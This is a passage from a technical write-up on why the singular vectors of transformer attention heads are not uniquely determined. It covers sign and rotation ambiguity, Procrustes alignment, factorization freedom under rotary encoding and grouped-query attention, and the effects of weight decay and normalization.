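An input of one unit along the first new read direction produces 2 units along the first new write direction and −1 along the second. The matrix is now a sum of four terms instead of two, so a claim like "this component reads X and writes Y" leaves out part of what happens to X.

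Absorbing $\Sigma$ into the write side avoids the middle matrix. The varimax method that *SCoCCA* describes does this by rotating $U\Sigma$ and $V$ by the same $R$. This gives two rank-one terms again, but their write directions are no longer at right angles. In the example, the cosine between them is −0.8, so for some inputs the two terms would largely cancel.

Rohe and Zeng's method rotates the two sides separately, by $R_1$ and $R_2$. It treats the middle matrix $R_1^T \Sigma R_2$ as an estimate of how the row factors interact with the column factors, so off-diagonal entries are acceptable in their setting. For a head, separate rotations would break the pairing between read and write directions even when the singular values are exactly equal. A varimax rule for heads could instead choose a single $R$ for both sides that maximizes the sum of their criteria.

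A shared rotation can create larger off-diagonal entries when the singular values in the group are more spread out. If the largest and smallest values differ by $w$, no off-diagonal entry of $R^T \Sigma R$ can exceed $w/2$. For singular values of 10.05 and 9.95, that limit is 0.05, or about half a percent of either value. In the model head whose 64 singular values decay from 10 to 0.6, rotating the first two components together could create entries of up to 0.22. Rotating all 64 could create entries of up to 4.7, which is larger than many of the singular values.

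### Aligning one basis with another

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment selects the basis closest to a reference. Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices with $m$ orthonormal columns each, for example the read directions of a group at two checkpoints. We want the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes

$$\|AQ - B\|_F^2 = 2m - 2 \operatorname{tr}(Q^T A^T B) .$$

The solution takes one small SVD, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) derives it for comparing networks. If the SVD is $A^T B = X C Y^T$, where $C$ is diagonal, then $\operatorname{tr}(Q^T A^T B) = \operatorname{tr}(C\, Y^T Q^T X)$. The matrix $Y^T Q^T X$ is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries are at most 1 and the trace is at most the sum of the entries of $C$. Choosing $Q = X Y^T$ reaches this bound.

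For a head, the same $Q$ should align both the reads and the writes. Minimizing the sum of the two squared distances gives the same solution, with $A^T B$ replaced by the sum of the read and write products. In the example with two singular values of 10, this procedure finds a rotation of about 53° that turns the second decomposition exactly into the first.

Putterman, Lim and colleagues used this two-sided alignment on network weights in *Learning on LoRAs* (2024). They trained networks to predict properties of a fine-tuned model, such as its accuracy, from the two factors of its LoRA updates. Before training, they rotated each pair of factors to match a template, a LoRA chosen at random from the training set. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) applied Procrustes alignment to the query and key matrices of two transformers before merging the two models. Neither paper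 aligned the singular vectors of a head, although the calculation would be the same.

For checkpoints of one training run, this is usually enough. For different seeds, researchers have to align the residual streams first. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this alignment on activations from five seeds of a small transformer, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. An autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed the other seeds' internal activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After a single Procrustes rotation at each site, fitted on one batch of text, it explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance. If such a rotation $Q$ maps stream vectors of one network to those of another, we can compare $Q M Q^T$ for a head in the first network with the OV matrix of a head in the second.

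### How alignment can create agreement

Procrustes alignment finds the best match between two sets of directions, even if they are unrelated. After alignment, the average cosine between matched vectors equals the average of the entries of $C$. These entries are the cosines of the principal angles, so the average is never negative.

*DiffATS* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the distance between random subspaces after alignment. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 1024-dimensional stream, the formula implies that matched directions have an average cosine of about 0.21, compared with zero for unaligned random vectors. The closest pair of directions in the two subspaces would have a cosine of about 0.48. A researcher who aligned the read directions of two unrelated heads could easily mistake these values for shared structure. Aligning small groups raises the cosine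 much less, to an average of about 0.04 for groups of two vectors.

An alignment's score also depends on whether it is measured on the data used to fit the alignment. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) fitted alignments on 50,000 artificial data points and scored them on separate ones. When the true correlation was set to 0.1, orthogonal alignment gave 0.093 and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.151. An orthogonal map is therefore fairly safe when there is plenty of held-out data, but researchers usually fit and score alignments of singular vectors on the same few vectors. One remedy is to fit $Q$ on the read directions and then measure agreement on the write directions. If the two groups correspond, the same rotation should also align their write directions. If they are unrelated, the average cosine between the write directions should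 be near zero.

A comparison should also report each principal angle and a random baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares subspaces of a Llama model's activations. It includes a baseline from 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, but it averages the cosines of the angles instead of listing the angles. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) shows why both the individual angles and the baseline matter. It compared the ten leading left singular vectors of the weight changes produced by different fine-tuning methods, across 144 attention matrices. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a method that trains on preferences between answers, the median largest angle was 90°, and the middle half of the values were between 89.6° and 89.8°. The paper interprets this as orthogonality "at every singular index".

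However, a largest angle near 90° shows only that at least one direction in each subspace is nearly orthogonal to the other subspace. In 1024 dimensions, two random ten-dimensional subspaces typically have a largest angle of about 89.7° and a smallest angle of about 80°. The median smallest angle in the paper was 54.6°, so the two methods seem to share at least one direction more closely than expected by chance.

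### Functions that do not depend on the basis

Another approach is to use only quantities that are the same in every allowed basis. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) introduces two neural networks built on this principle. They are designed to take the eigenvectors of graphs as inputs, and graphs often have exactly repeated eigenvalues. In one standard dataset, 64% of the molecules have at least one.

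SignNet, by Lim and colleagues, handles signs by applying a learned function $\phi$ to both $v$ and $-v$ for each eigenvector $v$ and adding the results, $\phi(v) + \phi(-v)$. Flipping $v$ swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. Lim and colleagues prove that every continuous function that does not depend on the sign of $v$ has this form. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, BasisNet takes $VV^T$ as its input, where the columns of $V$ span the eigenspace. Rotating the basis by $R$ leaves this input unchanged, since $(VR)(VR)^T = VV^T$, and every continuous function that does not depend on the rotation is a function of $VV^T$.

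Left and right singular vectors have to be processed together. A version of SignNet for OV matrices would use $\phi(u_k, v_k) + \phi(-u_k, -v_k)$, since processing each side separately would lose the sign of $u_k \cdot v_k$, which distinguishes reinforcing from cancelling. For a group of tied singular values, $U_g V_g^T$ captures both subspaces and how the head pairs them, while $U_g U_g^T$ and $V_g V_g^T$ capture only the subspaces.

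Token reading can also be made independent of the basis. If $t$ is a token's row of the unembedding, the length $\|V_g^T t\|$ measures how strongly the token lies in the group's read subspace. However, this length merges the themes of the individual directions and doesn't distinguish opposite ends, such as fire and ice. This may be acceptable if the group is the natural unit. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* allows for features that occupy a small subspace spanned by several singular vectors.

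An invariant can also discard too much. Putterman and colleagues fed one of their networks only the singular values of each LoRA update. They point out that negating one factor leaves these values unchanged but reverses the sign of the update, which can ruin the fine-tuned model. Two of their other networks avoid this problem: one takes the full product of the two factors, and the other takes a learned, smaller version of it. Both inputs are the same however the update is factored, but they change when its sign is reversed.

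### Why no rule can choose a basis continuously

The earlier argument that every sign rule must be discontinuous somewhere extends to whole bases. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that when orthogonal $m \times m$ matrices act on $m \times n$ matrices with $n > m$, no continuous rule can pick one representative from every set of equivalent matrices. Here the rows are the $m$ basis vectors for a group of nearly equal singular values, so $n$ is 1024 in GPT-2 medium. When $m = 1$, the only choice is the sign of one vector.

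No rule can choose an orthonormal basis for every tied group so that the basis varies continuously with the weights. Suppose such a rule exists, and a head reads from and writes to the same $m$-dimensional subspace with equal strength in every direction. Fix $m - 1$ orthonormal directions in the subspace, and let the last one, $v$, turn through a half circle at right angles to them. The orthogonal matrix that expresses the rule's basis in terms of $v$ and the fixed directions varies continuously, and its determinant is always 1 or −1, so the determinant stays constant. After the half turn, the head is the same as at the start, so the rule must return the same basis. But $v$ has become $-v$, which reverses the sign of the determinant and contradicts its being constant.

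A rule can still work in a limited region, even though the result rules out one that works everywhere. Lyu and colleagues show that aligning the basis to a fixed reference gives a unique and continuous choice as long as the subspace contains no direction perpendicular to the reference subspace. The half turn violates this condition at 90°, but the condition should usually hold for nearby checkpoints.

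Dym and colleagues propose weighted frames, which average a function over several bases. The weights change gradually, so no basis appears or disappears abruptly. The average is continuous, but it doesn't single out any directions to name. It can also involve many bases, since the paper's bound is 2,048 for a pair of vectors with 1,024 entries and about 2.1 million for three such vectors.

### Uses on weights and on other data

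Several of these methods have been used on network weights, but none of the examples in the table's middle column involves choosing a basis for a group of an OV matrix's singular vectors with nearly equal singular values.

| Method | Uses on network weights | Uses on activations or other data |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax and kurtosis criteria | Single MLP neurons (Avrahamy and colleagues) | News articles (Rohe and Zeng), image embeddings (*SCoCCA*), language-model activations (*ICA Lens*) |
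| Procrustes alignment | LoRA factors (Putterman and colleagues), query and key matrices (*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*) | Activations across seeds (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*), images, videos and physical simulations (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Principal angles | Attention heads (*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*), fine-tuning updates (*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*) | Activation subspaces (*Arithmetic in the Wild*) |
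| Networks that ignore the basis | LoRA updates (Putterman and colleagues) | Graphs, molecules and triangle meshes (SignNet and BasisNet) |
| Weighted frames | – | Constructions for point clouds (Dym and colleagues) |

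## Why can one OV matrix be split into value and output matrices in many ways?

Sign flips and rotations change how we describe a fixed OV matrix, but that matrix can also be factored in many ways. A model file stores the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ separately instead of their product, and infinitely many other pairs would give the same head. The choice of pair doesn't change the SVD of the product, but it changes the SVDs of the separate factors and the coordinates of the value vectors.

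### Changing coordinates inside a head

Many models add a learned bias $b_V$ to each value, so the value at source token $j$ is $W_V x_j + b_V$. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $G$ and make the replacements

$$W_V \to G W_V, \qquad b_V \to G b_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O G^{-1} .$$

This multiplies every value vector by $G$. The head then takes weighted sums of the values over token positions, and $G$ factors out of each sum. The new output matrix cancels it:

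$$W_O G^{-1} \sum_j A_{ij}\, G\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) .$$

The cancellation works because a standard head applies no nonlinear function between $W_V$ and $W_O$. The softmax only affects the weights $A_{ij}$, and each weight multiplies a whole value vector.

If $W_V$ and $W_O$ both have rank $d_h$, the replacement above is the only way to change the two matrices without changing their product. Suppose $W_O' W_V' = W_O W_V$. Then $W_O'$ and $W_O$ have the same column space, so $W_O' = W_O H$ for some invertible $H$. Substituting gives $W_O (H W_V' - W_V) = 0$, and since the columns of $W_O$ are linearly independent, $W_V' = H^{-1} W_V$. This is the same replacement with $G = H^{-1}$.

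For almost all weights, the function computed by an attention layer taken by itself determines each head's OV matrix. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) quote a theorem that implies this in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has rank $d_h$ and that no two heads have the same QK matrix. Two layers that compute the same function must then have the same heads, possibly in a different order, and the weights of matching heads can differ only by invertible matrices that cancel in the QK and OV products. In a full network, the OV matrices can change without changing the network's function, because one can also rotate the residual stream or move the normalization gain into the weights.

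The value bias $b_V$ is redundant in another way. Because the attention weights sum to one, it adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ to the head's output at every position, so one can move that vector into the layer's output bias. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* does this by default when it prepares a model for analysis.

### What the separate factors show

Take a two-dimensional head with $W_V = I$ and $W_O = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$, and let $G = \operatorname{diag}(10, 1)$. The new factors are

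$$W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O' W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

| Matrix | Before: singular values and leading direction | After: singular values and leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| $W_V$ | 1, 1 (none) | 10, 1 (first axis) |
| $W_O$ | 2, 1 (first axis) | 1, 0.2 (second axis) |
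| $W_O W_V$ | 2, 1 (first axis) | 2, 1 (first axis) |

Someone who decomposed only the output matrix would conclude that the first version of the head writes mainly along the first axis and the second version mainly along the second, even though both versions give the same output for every input.

A matrix $G$ that isn't diagonal can turn the right singular vectors of $W_V$ in GPT-2 medium into any orthonormal basis of the head's 64-dimensional read subspace, with any positive singular values. It can't change the subspace, because the rows of $G W_V$ are combinations of the rows of $W_V$. The column space of $W_O$ stays fixed for the same reason. So one can safely compute principal angles between the read subspaces of two heads from their value matrices alone, but a token list for the leading singular vector of $W_V$ depends on how the OV matrix is split.

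This also complicates the results of Staats and colleagues, who decomposed the value matrices of all the heads in a layer together. Multiplying one head's value block by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 could add up to $d_h$ large singular values to the layer's spectrum without changing what the model computes. Interpreting the outliers they found in the stored weights as properties of the model's computation therefore requires assuming that training doesn't produce arbitrary splits. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is less risky, since fine-tuning starts from the original split.

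### Queries and keys

The score between two tokens is the dot product of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$. We can multiply the keys by any invertible $G$ if we multiply the queries by the transpose of its inverse, $G^{-T}$:

$$(G^{-T} W_Q)^T (G W_K) = W_Q^T G^{-1} G W_K = W_Q^T W_K .$$

Papers differ on how large this freedom is. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* allows any invertible matrix, as do Tran and colleagues. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* allows any invertible matrix for values and outputs but only orthogonal ones for queries and keys. The reason given is that the score is an ordinary dot product, which a general invertible matrix would not preserve.

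If the same matrix $S$ multiplies both queries and keys, $S$ must be orthogonal to preserve the scores. The scores stay the same only if $W_Q^T (S^T S - I) W_K = 0$, and for matrices of rank $d_h$ this forces $S^T S = I$. But $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are separate parameters, so they can change differently. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves every score unchanged, and neither operation is orthogonal. In a standard head, any invertible matrix can therefore be applied to the queries if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys. Only orthogonal matrices, apart from overall rescaling, would work in a model that scales every query and key to length one before taking the dot product.

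An invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix has 4,096 free parameters, while an orthogonal one has 2,016. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, therefore describes an earlier paper on rotations in attention as covering roughly half of the freedom.

Biases on the queries and keys have to change with the weights, to $G^{-T} b_Q$ and $G b_K$. Morrow also shows that the key bias has no effect on attention. It adds $(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T b_K$ to the score, which is the same for every source token $j$, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output. The query bias can affect attention because its term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ depends on the source token.

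### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, which leaves both freedoms intact. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different frequency for each pair. Let $R_n$ be the matrix that performs these rotations for position $n$. Leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

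$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j .$$

A rotation $R_n$ is now between $W_Q^T$ and $W_K$, so $G^{-1}$ and $G$ no longer cancel automatically. The scores stay the same only if $G^{-1} R_n G = R_n$ for every relative position $n$, so $G$ must commute with all the rotations.

To see which matrices do, divide $G$ into $2 \times 2$ blocks, one for each combination of two frequency planes. The block $B$ that connects planes with frequencies $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$ must satisfy $R(n\varphi_a) B = B R(n\varphi_b)$ for all $n$, where $R(\alpha)$ is a plane rotation by the angle $\alpha$. If the frequencies differ, only $B = 0$ does so. Within a single plane, the matrices that commute with every rotation are

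$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix} = r \begin{pmatrix} \cos\psi & -\sin\psi \\ \sin\psi & \cos\psi \end{pmatrix} ,$$

that is, a rotation by $\psi$ and a scaling by $r$. The keys in that plane turn by $\psi$ and grow by $r$, and the queries turn by $\psi$ and shrink by $r$. With two free numbers in each of $d_h/2$ planes, a head of dimension 64 keeps 64 free parameters out of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that a rotary attention layer has no other query-key freedom, under mild conditions.

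*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches the same result and adds that equal frequencies would give $G$ more freedom. If $m$ planes had the same frequency, $G$ could also mix them with each other, which gives $2m^2$ free parameters instead of $2m$. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. The unrotated coordinates all have frequency zero, so any invertible matrix can still mix them.

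Rotary encoding also gives the head a different QK matrix $W_Q^T R_n W_K$ for every distance $n$. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the matrix for distance zero, where a token attends to itself, so its singular vectors may be a poor guide to how the head scores tokens far apart. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have rank $d_h$, all these matrices still share the same two singular subspaces. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, separates the distance-zero matrix from the part that varies with distance and uses their relative size to predict which heads copy repeated patterns.

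None of this touches the values. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate them, so the full freedom to split the OV matrix remains.

### Heads that share keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries and output matrices but share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. If heads 1 to $g$ share $W_V$, replacing it by $G W_V$ changes the values of all of them, so every output matrix in the group needs the same correction:

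$$W_O^{(h)} \to W_O^{(h)} G^{-1} \qquad \text{for } h = 1, \dots, g .$$

The freedom is therefore one matrix per group instead of one per head, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes. In a layer with 32 query heads, 8 value heads and a head dimension of 128, this reduces the value-output freedom from 524,288 parameters to 131,072.

Each head still has its own OV matrix $W_O^{(h)} W_V$, and none of these products changes. But all the heads in a group read from the same subspace, the row space of the shared $W_V$, so identical read subspaces in two such heads are not evidence of what they learned. Their read directions can still differ, because each output matrix weights the shared values differently.

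### How many parameters are redundant

For a head of GPT-2 medium, $W_V$ and $W_O$ contain $2 \times 1024 \times 64 = 131{,}072$ weights. The choice of $G$ accounts for 4,096 degrees of freedom, which leaves 126,976 that affect the OV matrix. Counting the free parameters of the SVD gives the same total. Each set of 64 orthonormal vectors in 1024 dimensions has $64 \times 1024 - 64 \times 65/2 = 63{,}456$ free parameters, and two such sets plus 64 singular values make 126,976.

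Morrow shows that if $H$ heads divide the width of the residual stream equally, the redundant share is $1/(2H)$. The share is therefore 1/2 with one head and 1/32, or about 3%, with the 16 heads of GPT-2 medium. He suggests that this may be part of why several small heads work better than one large one. That effect would be hard to separate from the more obvious explanation that several heads can attend to different tokens at once.

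For a whole transformer with $n_t$ layers, $n_h$ heads per layer and stream dimension $d_e$, van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts

$$2\, n_t\, n_h\, d_h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_e - 1)(d_e - 2)$$

redundant parameters. The first term covers the query-key and value-output freedoms. The second covers rotations of the residual stream, restricted to those that leave the vector of all ones in place because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. (It applies only once the normalization gain has been moved into the weights.) The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, with $d_h = 64$ and $d_e = 768$, so the count is

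$$2 \times 12 \times 12 \times 4096 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 767 \times 766 = 1{,}179{,}648 + 293{,}761 = 1{,}473{,}409 ,$$

or 1.3% of the model's parameters. The formula leaves out biases. By Morrow's argument, GPT-2's key and value biases add another 18,432 redundant parameters.

Van Nierop also gives 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but that figure is too high. LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which reduces the query-key part from about 84 million to 0.7 million, so the total should be about 118 million.

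### What weight decay favours

All splits of an OV matrix give the same output, but training may favour some of them. Most training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty depends on the split. In the example with $W_O W_V = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$, the squared weights sum to 7 for the first split and 102.04 for the second.

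To find the split with the smallest sum, start from the best one and change it slightly, with $G = I + \epsilon H$ for a small $\epsilon$ and any matrix $H$. To first order in $\epsilon$,

$$\|G W_V\|_F^2 + \|W_O G^{-1}\|_F^2 = \|W_V\|_F^2 + \|W_O\|_F^2 + 2\epsilon \operatorname{tr}\!\left[ H \left( W_V W_V^T - W_O^T W_O \right) \right] .$$

At a minimum, the last term has to be zero for every $H$, which is only possible if

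$$W_V W_V^T = W_O^T W_O .$$

Factors with this property are called balanced. In the example, the balanced split gives both factors the diagonal entries $\sqrt{2}$ and 1, and the squared weights sum to 6.

Balancing removes only part of the freedom. If $S$ is orthogonal, replacing $W_V$ by $S W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O S^T$ preserves the balance condition $W_V W_V^T = W_O^T W_O$, because both sides become $S W_V W_V^T S^T$. It also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. So weight decay can determine how the head's strength is divided between the two factors, but not the axes of the value vectors. For a head dimension of 64, this leaves 2,016 of the factorization's 4,096 degrees of freedom.

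For queries and keys without rotary encoding, the condition is $W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T$, which again allows both matrices to be transformed by the same orthogonal matrix. With rotary encoding, weight decay fixes the scale in each frequency plane but leaves the angle free.

With weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps brings the value and output matrices toward balance at a predictable rate. Let $D = W_V W_V^T - W_O^T W_O$, which is zero when the matrices are balanced, and let $\nabla$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the OV matrix. The loss changes both terms of $D$ at the same rate, $-(C + C^T)$ with $C = W_O^T \nabla W_V^T$, so without weight decay $D$ keeps its starting value throughout training. If each weight also shrinks at a rate $\lambda$, $D$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Real training uses larger steps and other optimizers, so a trained head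 need not be balanced. Checking a particular head only requires comparing two $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, $W_V W_V^T$ and $W_O^T W_O$.

Weight decay also affects the OV matrix itself. For a balanced split, the sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the singular values, $2 \sum_k \sigma_k$. Penalizing the factors therefore penalizes that sum, which tends to push small singular values to zero. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both the query-key and the value-output products, and that this can make language models worse. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the default weight decay left attention matrices with nearly full rank, and that only a much stronger setting of 1.0 cut the rank of the QK matrices roughly in half. So a normally trained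 head probably still has most of its $d_h$ components to interpret.

### Does Adam favour a basis?

Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes inside a head. If we rotate the value coordinates by $S$, the gradient rotates with them, and so does every later step. The usual random starting weights have no preferred axes either. Adam, the basis of most optimizers used for language models, does have preferred axes because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients.

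Suppose two weights connect the same stream coordinate to two value coordinates, and their gradient is $(3, 1)$. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient, so it changes both weights by the same amount and moves against $(1, 1)$. If the two value coordinates are rotated by 45° before the step, the gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. Adam again moves against $(1, 1)$, but this direction is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original coordinates. Two copies of a head that compute the same function before the step will therefore generally compute different functions after it.

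Adam can also change the split without changing the function. The loss is constant along the directions that only change the split, so its gradient has no component along them. Morrow notes that an optimizer that rescales the gradient or adds momentum can still move the weights in these directions, and he observed this in small training runs.

So Adam can favour some axes over others, but this doesn't tell us whether the effect is large or whether the favoured axes mean anything. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) deliberately added a preferred direction to each head. They drew new query and value biases for each batch instead of learning them. Since training can't transform these biases to match a new $G$, most changes to the split alter the output.

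They trained models with 124 million parameters using four optimizers. Simple optimizers improved substantially and in some cases caught up with more complex adaptive ones. They report that individual heads used the added direction to amplify meaningful classes of tokens. This suggests that head coordinates can acquire meaning when something in training singles them out, but it doesn't show that ordinary training with Adam singles them out. A more direct test would be to rotate a normally trained head's value coordinates at random and see whether individual coordinates become harder to interpret.

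### A canonical split

Researchers who need one particular split can construct it from the SVD of the OV matrix. Keep the first $d_h$ components of $U \Sigma V^T$ and set

$$W_O = U \Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_V = \Sigma^{1/2} V^T .$$

These factors are balanced, since $W_V W_V^T$ and $W_O^T W_O$ both equal $\Sigma$. Any other balanced split has the form $W_O = U \Sigma^{1/2} S^T$ and $W_V = S \Sigma^{1/2} V^T$ for some orthogonal $S$. Weight decay does not determine $S$, and the canonical split sets $S = I$. Coordinate $k$ of the value vector is then $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\, v_k^T x$, and $W_O$ writes it along $u_k$. In this split, the subheads of Dar and colleagues are the singular components.

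The canonical split has the same ambiguities as the SVD, namely the joint signs of paired left and right singular vectors and the rotations among singular vectors whose singular values are equal or nearly equal. Morrow derives the same form for queries and keys but considers it impractical to enforce during training, because doing so would take repeated SVDs in every attention layer.

Dividing the singular values evenly is also a convention. TransformerLens has an experimental option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, which is off by default and puts all the singular values into the value matrix. In the column notation used here, it sets $W_V = \Sigma V^T$ and $W_O = U$. The output matrix then preserves lengths, so the weighted sum of values inside the head has the same length as the head's output. For queries and keys, where there is no obvious reason to treat the two sides differently,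 the option puts a factor of $\sqrt{\Sigma}$ into each matrix.

To handle query and key biases, the option treats each bias as the weight of an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, decomposes the enlarged matrix, and then separates the biases again. The resulting vectors are orthogonal with the extra coordinate included, but may not be after it is removed. In a rotary model, the query-key half of the procedure would generally change the attention scores, because the matrix $G$ it implies doesn't have to commute with the rotations.

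In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share $W_V$, so a $G$ that puts one head into canonical form will usually not do the same for the others. A fairer choice is to stack the group's output matrices vertically and decompose the stack times $W_V$. This gives the whole group one set of read directions, though they will generally differ from those of each head's own OV matrix.

A split can also be chosen for purposes other than interpretation. For example, two splits of the same OV matrix lead to different models once their numbers are rounded. *GaugeQuant* rotates the value coordinates to suppress outliers, so that rounding to a few bits degrades the model less. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged because rotary encoding allows too few rotations there to help.

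### Fixing the value coordinates during training

A more radical approach is to change the architecture so that value coordinates are no longer arbitrary. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each value through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

$$v = \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_V x) .$$

Each coordinate, or channel, is meant to be near 1 when some feature is present at a token and near 0 when it isn't. The output matrix remains unconstrained. The sigmoid adds no parameters, but it removes almost all of the freedom to change the split, because it acts on each channel separately and so doesn't commute with a general $G$.

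The channels can still be reordered, and a channel can still be reversed if the layer has an output bias. Negating a row of $W_V$ turns $v$ into $1 - v$. Because the attention weights sum to one, negating the matching column of $W_O$ and adding a constant to the bias restores the output. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether a channel detects a feature or its absence.

Training adds two penalties to make the channels readable. One is proportional to the sum of $|v|$ and favours channels that are usually off, so it also distinguishes a feature from its absence. The other is proportional to the sum of $v(1 - v)$ and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Oskin explains that the first penalty would have no effect in an ordinary head, because training could multiply the values by a small number $\alpha$ and divide $W_O$ by it, making the penalty arbitrarily small without changing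 the output. This is the split freedom with $G = \alpha I$. Weight decay would limit it, since $W_O$ would have to grow. With a sigmoid, a value can get close to zero only if the channel actually switches off.

An earlier attempt instead constrained the head's output by tying it to the token embeddings. The values collapsed to constants that only reproduced how common each token is.

Oskin trained five designs with 125 million parameters. Some applied the sigmoid to only half or three quarters of the heads, and some combined pairs of detectors into "A and B" and "A and not B". He counted a channel as selective if its value varied across tokens and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 at more than half of them. In most configurations, 44% to 62% of the channels were selective, and the share rose to 70% to 95% in the deepest layers. In one design, applying both penalties reduced the share to 38% because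 many channels almost never switched on.

A selective channel isn't always interpretable. In the examples Oskin examined, about half of the selective channels had a clear theme, such as abstract concepts ("body", "mind", "love", "idea") or business and taxes, and the rest responded to a mixture of things. Ordinary heads also can't serve as a comparison, because their values are unbounded and so can't be judged by how close they are to 0 or 1.

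Most of the models performed about as well as a conventional one, but each result comes from a single training run. The clearest loss occurred when every head used the plain sigmoid and only the first penalty. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 21.4%, compared with 25.4% for the conventional model. Adding the second penalty raised it to 23.1%.

This design has meaningful coordinates but no OV matrix. With a sigmoid between the two factors, the product $W_O W_V$ no longer describes what the head does, so its singular vectors don't give the head's read and write directions. Instead, each row of $W_V$ is the read direction of one channel, and the matching column of $W_O$ is the direction that channel writes. Neither set of directions has to be orthogonal.

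## Why do normalization and data scaling change the singular vectors?

The SVD of an OV matrix depends on the units of the residual stream, though not on how the matrix is factored. It finds the input that a head stretches most, which requires a measure of length for both inputs and outputs. The ordinary SVD measures length as the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, which counts one unit of every coordinate equally.

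### Rotating and rescaling the stream

If we rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, the OV matrix becomes

$$Q M Q^T = (QU)\,\Sigma\,(QV)^T .$$

Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular vectors with it but leaves the singular values unchanged. The vectors' token lists also stay the same, because the unembedding rotates too.

Unequal rescaling is different. Suppose we measure the toy head's first coordinate in units twice as large, so that its numbers halve. The matrix becomes

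$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which happens to be the transpose of the original. The singular values are still 10 and 5, but the leading component now reads along $(1, 0)$ and writes along $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of the reverse. Converting the old read direction to the new units would give a multiple of $(1.2, 0.8)$, which is 34° away from the new one.

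A transformer's normalization singles out one measure of length. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rescaling the coordinates unequally would change that number by a different factor for each input, and no fixed change to the weights could compensate. Fixed changes can compensate only for rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, allows only the rotations that van Nierop counted. This supports using ordinary length for the stream as it enters the normalization, although changes of equal length in different directions can still affect later layers very differently.

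### The gain and the matrix after it

After dividing, the network multiplies each coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $g_i$. If it then applies a matrix $W$, only the product $W \operatorname{diag}(g)$ affects what the network computes. Multiplying the gain into the matrix is called folding, and it can change the leading read direction. For example, if $W = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$ and $g = (1, 3)$, the leading read direction of $W$ is the first axis, but the product is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 3)$, whose leading read direction is the second axis.

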